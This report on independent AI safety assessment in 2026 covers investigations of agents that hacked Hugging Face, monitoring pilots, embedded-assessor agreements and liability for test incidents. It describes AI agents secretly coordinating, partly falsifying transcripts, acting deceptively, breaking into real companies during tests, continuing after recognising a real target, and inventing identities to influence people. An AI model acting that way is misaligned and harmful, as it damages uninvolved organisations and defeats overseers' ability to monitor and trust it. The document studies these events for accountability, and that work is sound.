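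The team had planned to spend two days on site at OpenAI, ending on July 31, but spent six in total. In its first report, the team raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, so OpenAI invited it back for August 5 and 6. The team then pointed out in its second report that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited it back for August 15 and 16 and supplied a fuller set of transcripts.

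The extra visits corrected at least one misunderstanding. The team had thought that a word recurring in the agents' messages named a project stage. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organized much of the others' work. If they had stopped after two days, they might have misdescribed how the agents coordinated.

The three investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw written reasoning. They couldn't read that much in the time they had, so they gave much of the analysis to other AI agents. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI, though METR took no payment.

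METR says the AI agents that did the analysis were often unreliable. Greenblatt wrote that their output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to the magazine Mother Jones. In one case, an analysis agent summarized a transcript without making clear that the agent in it had acted deceptively. The team asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. Such mistakes are hard to catch because a reassuring summary gives readers little reason to open the transcript. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated.

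The team found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated were communicating with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. The first finding is better supported because it rests largely on a record of who sent messages. The second required inferring motives from the agents' written reasoning, with help from the unreliable analysts.

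OpenAI also limited what the team could investigate. It set the period, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's plans for preventing a repeat. The team couldn't run the internal model most involved in the attack, because OpenAI had withdrawn it, even from its own researchers. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it can't show how common such behavior was at OpenAI or whether OpenAI has dealt with the cause.

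OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The private version that METR gave OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 of them, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report.

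METR also says that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents affected some of its judgment calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. The disclosure is useful because comparing the public and private versions would show what OpenAI removed, but not what the team had decided to word more gently.

### Three weeks with OpenAI's monitoring system

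OpenAI uses software to monitor its own AI agents for signs of misbehavior. From July 21 to August 11, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested how well this monitoring worked. OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, according to the news outlet CNA. They were accompanied on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

The pilot found several weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI told the two nonprofits that it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the nonprofits hadn't verified the fixes when they published a summary on October 22. They had assessed the system as it stood on or before July 21, at least three months before the summary, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked.

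OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Their terms were stricter than those of the Hugging Face investigation in one way, because they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Readers of the summary can't tell whether the missing material would change its conclusions. The nonprofits told CNA they expect more transparency in future evaluations.

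OpenAI has a good reason to keep the details secret, since a full account of the weaknesses could help someone exploit them. That reason doesn't apply to a one-sentence statement about whether the redactions were important. METR's Hugging Face report included such a statement without revealing what OpenAI had removed.

METR had done similar work on Anthropic's systems a few months earlier. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's list of publications, which dates the account to March 26, 2026. METR says an Anthropic employee proposed the exercise.

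In both exercises, the assessors found faults that the companies' own staff hadn't noticed or hadn't repaired. Neither exercise can show how much the assessors' access helped them, because no second team spent three weeks with less access. A company could make that comparison cheaply by having one assessor work from documents alone and another on site, then checking which faults only the on-site assessor found.

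### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September

Both jobs at OpenAI were temporary. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a more lasting arrangement and committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators from outside organizations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), describes this commitment as a pledge of employee-level access.

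OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On September 12 he called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026). An employee can usually search internal documents, read colleagues' messages and ask questions without first applying for permission.

OpenAI published more detailed plans on September 22, in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the document defines a safety claim as a specific statement about a model's safety that evidence can test. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence supports the argument, whether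 staff followed the conditions it sets, and whether training rewarded deception.

An assessor would struggle to check the second point from outside the laboratory. Suppose a safety case assumes that someone reads every serious alert within an hour. The assessor could read the rule in a document, but to find out whether anyone followed it over a holiday weekend, she would need to see the alert records and probably talk to whoever was on duty.

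The same document gives developers time to fix problems before assessors publish, and lets developers request redactions. The delay resembles coordinated disclosure in software security. Redaction goes further, because it can keep information from the public even after the problem is fixed.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced a comparable set of embedded assessments since the pledge, but METR has continued to examine the company's work in other ways. It published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. It then reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings (October 20) and one on the risks of automated research (November 5). METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025, before the pledge, so these reviews aren't clear evidence that Anthropic is carrying it out.

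They can still tell the public a lot. The November review covered Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own model development and raised concern in the field about how close companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI on its own, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it signed in September.

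The assessments cover models during training and use inside OpenAI, rather than finished products. The table uses three terms from training. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and learns from the scores it gets. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task as intended, as when a coding model alters the test meant to check its program.

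The entries for Apollo Research and Transluce come mainly from their own announcements, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively. Those for Goodfire and METR come mainly from OpenAI's announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it. A dash marks an unconfirmed term, which the agreement may still include.

| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
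|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and would OpenAI detect it? | What do models' internal workings reveal about problems in training? | What misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run did its tests and monitors miss? | How well do OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking? |
| Duration | Four months, with six people | — | — | Six weeks, from early December |
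| Access | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Relevant checkpoints, which METR can run itself, plus transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw reasoning, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
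| Approval of the assessor's staff | — | — | — | OpenAI approves each embedded person |
| Contact with employees | Approved employees. Others only after informing OpenAI | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | — | Approved researchers |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | — | — | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
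| Publication | Two reports | Findings as the work progresses | — | One report, covering released models only |
| Dispute route | — | — | — | An OpenAI contact, then executives and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go to the committee directly |

The four also share some rules. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols on matters including secure on-site work, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and how long assessors wait before publishing.

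Apollo will try to test four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their controls, that strong tests don't bring out such behavior, that it hasn't happened during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Testing the third claim requires access to OpenAI's internal records, because Apollo's own tests of a model can't show what copies of it have already done while writing the company's code.

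METR can set its own priorities within the training run it will study and run the relevant checkpoints itself to see how they behave. It can also search the run's transcripts for signs of misbehavior, though this works best for kinds of misbehavior that someone has already thought of. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second test of the monitoring system.

Goodfire's work is the least like an outside assessment. It will help OpenAI's researchers debug training runs, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but whether it gives outsiders evidence they can rely on depends on what Goodfire publishes.

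### What Apollo and Transluce may publish

Apollo has agreed to publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, according to posts by Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI's monitoring failed for a weekend. If Apollo finds a gap in the monitoring records, it has established the finding itself and can publish it, subject to redaction. If the records are gone, Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers that it refused, but can't publish the engineer's account.

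The rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumors or an engineer's mistaken memories. Its drawback is greatest for facts that leave no record, such as what a manager said when someone proposed delaying a training run. OpenAI's shared protocols have a section on employee discussions and attestation, so the other assessors may face a similar rule.

Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. Each report will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. This right gives OpenAI more reason to avoid refusals, since readers will learn of at least some of them.

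Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars it from publishing results about such models. If Transluce found that the internal model often deceived testers and that OpenAI's evaluations missed this, its public report could discuss only how the evaluations performed on released models.

Agents running on an internal model took part in the Hugging Face incident, and METR was able to describe what they did. Under Transluce's terms, an assessor would have had to leave those agents out of its public account. Developers also tend to use new models internally before releasing them, so a bar on public reporting about internal-only models may delay when the public learns of a problem, just when a warning would be most useful.

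Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which it describes as an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce found a problem in an internal model, the committee would learn of it and could question OpenAI's executives about it.

Apart from the two restrictions, Transluce has the final say over the text of its report. It will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined, and will document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard for evaluators. It plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but the two organizations haven't settled the details.

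METR had more freedom over its earlier report on agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR, the companies had no right to approve the joint report, and it called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. It added that the exercise wasn't designed to provide robust accountability. Companies may also find a joint report easier to accept than one that names a single company's failings.

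### How far this is from an employee's access

None of the four assessors has the access that Altman appeared to promise in September. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees.

She also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages contain things that nobody would think to put in a safety document. For example, an engineer might have written that an alert was probably a false alarm and that they would look at it on Monday. That message would tell an assessor more about whether staff followed a safety case than the written rule would.

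Mother Jones criticized OpenAI's control over who its assessors are and whom they speak to. It reported that OpenAI approves the members of the research teams in many cases and can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. It also objected that OpenAI gives each assessor different terms, with very different amounts of time and access. The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

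The assessors' terms can reasonably differ. Transluce is examining a set of tests, and six weeks may be enough for a first look, while Apollo needs longer to follow a model from training into use. The bigger problem is that OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. An assessor who discovers in the fifth week that the important records belong to another team may not get to see them.

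In October METR published a proposal for how outsiders could assess the worst that a developer's AI agents might plausibly do. According to Mother Jones, METR proposed that assessors should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less expansive than this. OpenAI's description of METR's access mentions checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run, but not training code. OpenAI also says assessors may receive source code if their evaluation needs it, so METR could still get some. Even then, a study of one run can't show whether the same problems arose in other runs.

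OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessment currently has no standards and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally. Ahmad said the assessors were getting deep access to some of OpenAI's most sensitive tools and models.

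Her point is fair as a comparison with earlier practice. Most pre-release assessors have had a week or two with a nearly finished model, whereas Apollo will have four months and can look at models while OpenAI is still training them. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and thought the four organizations were good choices, but he insisted that OpenAI hadn't kept Altman's promise. He noted that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House Accord and didn't mention the promise.

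OpenAI also has reasons to be careful. Reuters reported in October that AI companies worry embedded assessors could take proprietary information to rivals. Assessors can also be targets for thieves. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

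These risks justify strict control over what leaves the building, but they are a weaker reason to limit what a trusted assessor can read inside it. During the summer pilot, METR's and Redwood's researchers worked under escort on devices that stayed on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could let an assessor search selected Slack channels under the same conditions. The assessor would still remember what she read, but OpenAI's protocols already provide for cooling-off periods, which limit how soon someone can take on work that creates a conflict.

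### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October, between Altman's promise and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. It said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Koch and two co-authors report that the three deny this and say they don't believe they dealt with outside parties beyond what their jobs required.

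The cases of Balesni and Korbak involve outside assessors. Balesni says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he had talked too much to third-party safety organizations. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the evaluators investigating the Hugging Face incident. Wang, by contrast, says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had made accessible to her, and reported it within minutes.

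OpenAI has repeated its explanation publicly, but Koch and his co-authors say it has offered no further evidence. They help whistleblowers at AI companies speak out, so they aren't neutral observers. The former employees also have an interest in how people see the dismissals. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the information it wants to protect, so outsiders can't yet tell whose account is right.

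The dismissals could affect assessments whichever account is right. An employee deciding whether to answer an assessor's question has to guess how OpenAI will react. If she doesn't know exactly what her former colleagues did wrong, it is safest for her to say only what a manager has approved.

Assessors depend on employees to volunteer information as well as answer prepared questions. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". Assessors can request only the records they know about, but an employee can tell them that a second database exists or that the usual test leaves out the most worrying cases.

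A rough calculation shows how fear and restricted contact can reinforce each other. Suppose ten engineers know of a gap in the monitoring, and each independently has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an assessor. The chance that at least one mentions it is 89%. If fear of dismissal reduces each engineer's chance to 5%, the overall chance falls to 40%. If OpenAI has also approved only two of the ten as contacts and the others stay away, it falls to about 10%.

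Apollo's terms make it hard for the other eight to come forward discreetly. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with her. This lets OpenAI protect information on unrelated projects, but the company also learns who approached the assessors. Even if she takes that risk, the attestation rule may prevent Apollo from publishing what she says.

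She could still help by telling Apollo where to look, because Apollo can publish what it then establishes from the records. To make that likely, OpenAI would need to promise in writing not to punish employees for answering assessors' questions in good faith, and to let them complain to someone other than their managers. Transluce can already take disputes about access, redactions and other conditions of its work to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI could also let employees go to the committee if they think they have suffered for talking to an assessor.

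## Tests that harmed third parties, and who answers for them

In 2026, AI agents that developers were testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of companies that had not agreed to take part. In a typical test, an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Developers use the results to judge how much a model could help a criminal and which safeguards it needs before release.

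### The incidents

The table lists the incidents that developers and AISI disclosed in July and August. Irregular, which appears in three rows, is a security firm that builds and runs hacking tests for AI developers.

| Test | Who designed it | Who ran the environment | Who was harmed | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal evaluation | OpenAI, with a published benchmark | OpenAI | Hugging Face, and a customer of the cloud company Modal | Hugging Face on July 16, OpenAI on July 21 |
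| Anthropic's evaluations | Irregular and Anthropic | Irregular | Three organizations | Anthropic on July 30 |
| Meta's evaluation | Irregular | Irregular | One company | Meta in early August |
| OpenAI's evaluation with Irregular | Irregular | Irregular | An outside organization | OpenAI by August 7 |
| AISI's evaluation | AISI | AISI | Nobody, according to AISI | AISI in August |

No outside assessor was involved in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and obtained a limited amount of private data. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reported that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to relate to hacking tests. Hugging Face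 didn't know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack. OpenAI connected the attack to its test on July 20, before METR and Redwood began their own investigation.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what Anthropic found. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, they had it. In the most serious incident, the fictional company that Claude had to attack shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from the real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of its data.

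In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. In the third, an unreleased model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Opus 4.7 had also recognized that its target was real but carried on. Two of the three organizations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third on July 30.

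Six of the 141,006 runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read a few hundred transcripts would probably have missed them all. The earliest incidents dated from April, so Anthropic took about three months to find them.

Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for a similar break-in by its Muse Spark model, according to a CNN report quoted in the blogger Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. OpenAI acknowledged another such case. In August Irregular published its own findings but didn't give the total number of incidents. It argued that the disclosed cases came "from a single evaluation scenario" and weren't materially separate, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that each of the three incidents involved a different scenario.

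AISI had deliberately given its agents access to the live internet, and in 10 of 122 runs they took actions there that it hadn't authorized. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports 19 such actions. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence maintainers of open-source software. AISI said that the attempts failed, that no model escaped its test environment, and that it had notified the affected people and platforms. It also published the times at which it detected the actions and promised an independent review, so outsiders can check more of its account than of Irregular's.

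### One injured company and two possible defendants

The company whose database Claude reached could try to sue both Anthropic and Irregular. Irregular chose the fictional target's name and ran the test environment. Anthropic supplied the model and the instructions, which set no limits on where Claude could look. Anthropic hasn't named the company, so we'll assume California law applies.

To win a negligence case, the company would have to prove that a defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a loss that the law compensates. These requirements are settled law, but courts have not yet applied them to a test like this one.

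The company would have good evidence of carelessness. Anthropic has acknowledged that both firms could have reduced the risk by checking internet access before the tests and reviewing logs more thoroughly. Irregular blamed the matching name on "human oversight" and said that the real website wasn't widely known. It also warned that someone can register a matching web address after a test is designed. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that these explanations imply different failures and that Irregular hadn't said which one applied.

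Whether the website existed when Irregular chose the name could matter in court. If it did, a quick search would have revealed it. If someone registered it later, the company would have to argue that Irregular should have checked again. Either way, someone should have found out whether the test machines could reach the internet.

Neither firm could defend itself by saying that Claude had acted on its own. California's AB 316 has ruled out that defense since January 2026 for anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that caused harm. Defendants can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable, or argue that the injured company was partly responsible. Anthropic says that Claude used only basic techniques, so a court might reduce the damages if it found that the injured company had protected its systems badly.

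ImmuniWeb's *Irregular won't reveal if more AI labs were hit* includes a commentator's view that the law hasn't settled whether the developer, the testing firm or both owe the main duty to the companies harmed. Normally, a business isn't liable for an independent contractor's negligence. California makes an exception for work that is dangerous without special precautions, but courts developed that exception for physical work such as construction. Anthropic could be liable for its own negligence even if the exception doesn't apply.

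The kind of loss may be a bigger obstacle to a negligence claim. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local businesses couldn't recover purely financial losses for negligence if the leak hadn't injured anyone or damaged their property. If the company's only costs were investigating the break-in and replacing its credentials, Anthropic and Irregular would rely on that ruling. The company could reply that an intrusion into its servers damages its property, but it is unclear whether a court would agree.

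Suppose the company overcomes this obstacle and proves a loss of $300,000. The jury assigns 50% of the fault to Irregular, 40% to Anthropic and 10% to the company itself, so the company can recover $270,000. For economic losses like these, California lets it collect the full $270,000 from either defendant, which can then claim the other's share. If Irregular couldn't pay its $150,000 share, Anthropic would have to pay the full $270,000.

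### Hacking without intent

An anti-hacking claim would probably be harder to win. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access without authorization, and it rules out civil suits over negligently designed software. Anthropic and Irregular believed Claude couldn't reach the internet, so neither appears to have intended to enter the real company's systems.

The company could point out that Opus 4.7 recognized the target as real in all four runs. Courts often treat what an employee learns at work as something the employer knows. But a model isn't an employee, and extending the rule to AI agents is still only an argument. AB 316 wouldn't solve this problem, because it removes a defense but the company would still have to prove intent under federal law.

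Hugging Face reported the July attack to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The law doesn't require malice, so his statement doesn't settle whether OpenAI committed a crime, but a prosecutor would have to show that OpenAI intended its agents to enter computers without permission.

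A negligence case against OpenAI looks stronger. In late May, more than a month before the attack, an internal team saw an agent break the rules by reaching the internet, but the people who led the response to a related security incident in July didn't know what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warning signs, which would make it hard for the company to argue that the escape was unforeseeable.

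### Who finally pays

A developer and a testing firm can agree in advance who will pay for an accident. In an indemnity, one party promises to cover certain losses of the other. If Irregular had indemnified Anthropic in the example, Irregular would bear the full $270,000, including Anthropic's $120,000 share. If Anthropic had indemnified Irregular, Anthropic would bear the full amount. The indemnity binds only the two firms, so the injured company could still sue either one. It also protects a firm only to the extent that the other firm can pay.

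Insurance might cover some of the cost. California law doesn't let insurers pay for harm that a customer causes willfully, but they can pay for harm caused by carelessness. A policy may also exclude AI or limit the payment for each incident. If Irregular has a policy with such a limit, its claim that several break-ins were one incident could affect how much its insurer would pay.

In a stock market filing in November, Anthropic warned that the insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Insurers could more easily estimate the cost of a much smaller incident, such as a break-in that exposes a few hundred rows of data. But they have little experience of how often tests cause such break-ins, so they may charge a lot or decline to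 cover them.

### Legal action so far

No company harmed by these tests is known to have sued. States and campaign groups have brought cases, but these focus on developers' conduct rather than on compensating the companies whose systems the agents entered.

In early August, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, and 14 other Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reports that they thought OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. They also demanded that the company not punish employees for protected whistleblowing.

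On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law. They allege that the companies knowingly build systems they can't control, and want to block further development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property because of the conduct they complain about, so the companies will probably challenge the nonprofits' right to sue.

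California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, doesn't face that obstacle. He sued OpenAI on November 16 under the same law and also accused it of creating a public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it obstructed the state's investigation. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents when California sued. The larger figure counts losses of control, not successful attacks.

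OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has identified (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). He also said that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, including independent ones (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

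California wants the court to make OpenAI change how it tests models, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two named defendants could owe up to $400,000 in total, which OpenAI could easily afford. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement to a customer. An order restricting its tests might still cost OpenAI more than the penalties.

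Such an order could also affect outside assessors. California objects that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards when experimenting with models. But SecureBio learned what GPT-5.6 Sol could do with genetic sequences only because OpenAI gave it a version without the usual refusals. AISI also switched off the developers' filters for its hacking tests. If the court finds against OpenAI, it should distinguish removing a model's safeguards from removing them in an environment that can't contain the model. Otherwise developers might stop giving assessors the versions without safeguards that they need.

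The suit also gives developers a reason to disclose less, because California relies partly on what OpenAI has published about its own incidents. A developer that never looked for escaped agents would have less to publish. But California also accuses OpenAI of hiding incidents, so staying silent is legally risky too. Mills (2026) notes in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* that OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside assessors on the day California sued, though the timing alone doesn't show that the lawsuit prompted the agreements.

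### What changed for outside testing

On July 23, the day it started its review, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations, including those with outside partners. It gave no restart date in its July 30 disclosure. An automated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also mentions a temporary halt in training. Stopping the tests protected other companies while Anthropic looked for more incidents, but Anthropic also learned less about what its newest models could do.

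Anthropic promised to monitor test transcripts continuously and check its testing firms more thoroughly. OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments and restricting internet access. Irregular said it would keep rechecking its environments and have people review more of what the models do. It also plans to publish recommended practices, including standards for internet access during tests. These commitments are voluntary, and critics quoted in The Record noted that Irregular hadn't given dates or criteria that outsiders could use to judge its progress.

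Some of the proposed checks take little effort, such as stating in the instructions which systems are in scope. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if its instructions had done so. Other checks could make the tests less informative, because an agent that can't reach any real website may behave differently from one in normal use. AISI chose the more realistic test and accepted the risk of unsanctioned actions. That choice requires someone to watch the agents and stop them quickly.

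When several developers use the same testing firm, a mistake by that firm can affect all of them. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026) cites CNBC's finding that the testing firm Irregular was involved in all three developers' cases. A contract could require a testing firm to warn all its customers as soon as one of them finds that a test environment is open to the internet. Without such a rule, a confidentiality agreement with one developer might delay a warning to the others.

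Small assessors may struggle to pay for continuous monitoring, security staff and insurance. If developers demand all three from everyone they work with, the work will go to a few large firms. Developers should limit these demands to assessors who run agents that could attack real systems. A nonprofit that reads transcripts at OpenAI's offices can leak information, but it won't misconfigure an agent's network settings and let it break into a stranger's database.

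### Should the law limit assessors' liability?

Limiting liability would help small organizations stay in the field. Suppose a nonprofit has $2 million in assets and runs a hacking test with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $50 million in damage. The expected damage is only $50,000, but a single accident would bankrupt the nonprofit. It might sensibly refuse the work, and the developer might then test the model with less outside help. An assessor with unlimited liability bears much of the risk of looking for dangerous abilities, even though the public benefits when they are found.

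The case against limiting an assessor's liability is that an assessor that could never owe more than a small sum for its mistakes would have less reason to spend money on checking. Irregular's customers relied on it to know whether its test machines could reach the internet, and Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew they could. A limit could also leave an injured company to bear most of its losses, although that company had no say in the test.

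However, liability does little to make a small assessor careful if the assessor can't pay for the damage, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. If a $20,000 inspection would halve the risk in the nonprofit's test, it would prevent $25,000 of damage on average and be worth doing. But the nonprofit can't lose more than its $2 million, so the inspection would save it only $1,000 on average. A developer that had to pay the other $48 million would save $24,000 on average, so it would have good reason to insist on the inspection or pay for it.

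This is a reason to keep the developer fully liable to outsiders and have it indemnify small assessors above a fixed amount, rather than limit what injured companies can recover. If the nonprofit's share were capped at $500,000, the inspection would save it $250 instead of $1,000, which hardly changes its incentives. The injured company could still collect from the developer. An assessor should lose the indemnity if it ignored an agreed safety check or kept a test running after learning that an agent had reached a real network.

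The developer would also need the right to inspect the assessor's environment, since it can't insist on precautions it can't check. Anthropic and Irregular could have specified in their contract which of them had to confirm, before each test, that the machines couldn't reach the internet. Each would then have been less likely to assume the other had done the check, and a court could more easily have decided who was at fault if neither did.

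## Independence when the assessed company pays

A developer usually chooses its outside assessor, often pays it, and decides whether to let it test the next model. An assessor who reports bad news therefore risks losing work. Suppose a firm makes $100,000 in profit each year from assessing one developer's models. If the firm is known for mild reports, the developer renews nine times in ten, and the firm gets nine more annual contracts on average. If it is known for harsh reports, the developer renews six times in ten, and the firm gets an average of 1.5. Being candid about bad results would therefore cost the firm $750,000 in expected profit, even if the developer never threatens it or asks it to change a report.

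In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who works on rules for AI auditors, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." This secondhand account of unnamed evaluators is evidence that some of them worry about losing access, but it doesn't show that any of them changed a finding.

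### Dependence without a fee

An assessor who takes no payment from a company still depends on it for access to its models. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them, according to NPR. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Feedback can make a report more accurate, and METR and Redwood stand by their conclusions. But METR, which took no payment for that work, worried about discouraging developers from inviting assessors in, and paying it from another source wouldn't have removed that worry.

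An assessor may also have other business with the developer. In September, Anthropic chose Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Another part of Accenture works with Anthropic to get companies to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. NPR found that the two companies' press releases didn't address the possible conflict. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Nothing suggests that Faculty would do the same, but Accenture could lose more than the assessment contract if Faculty's report were unfavorable.

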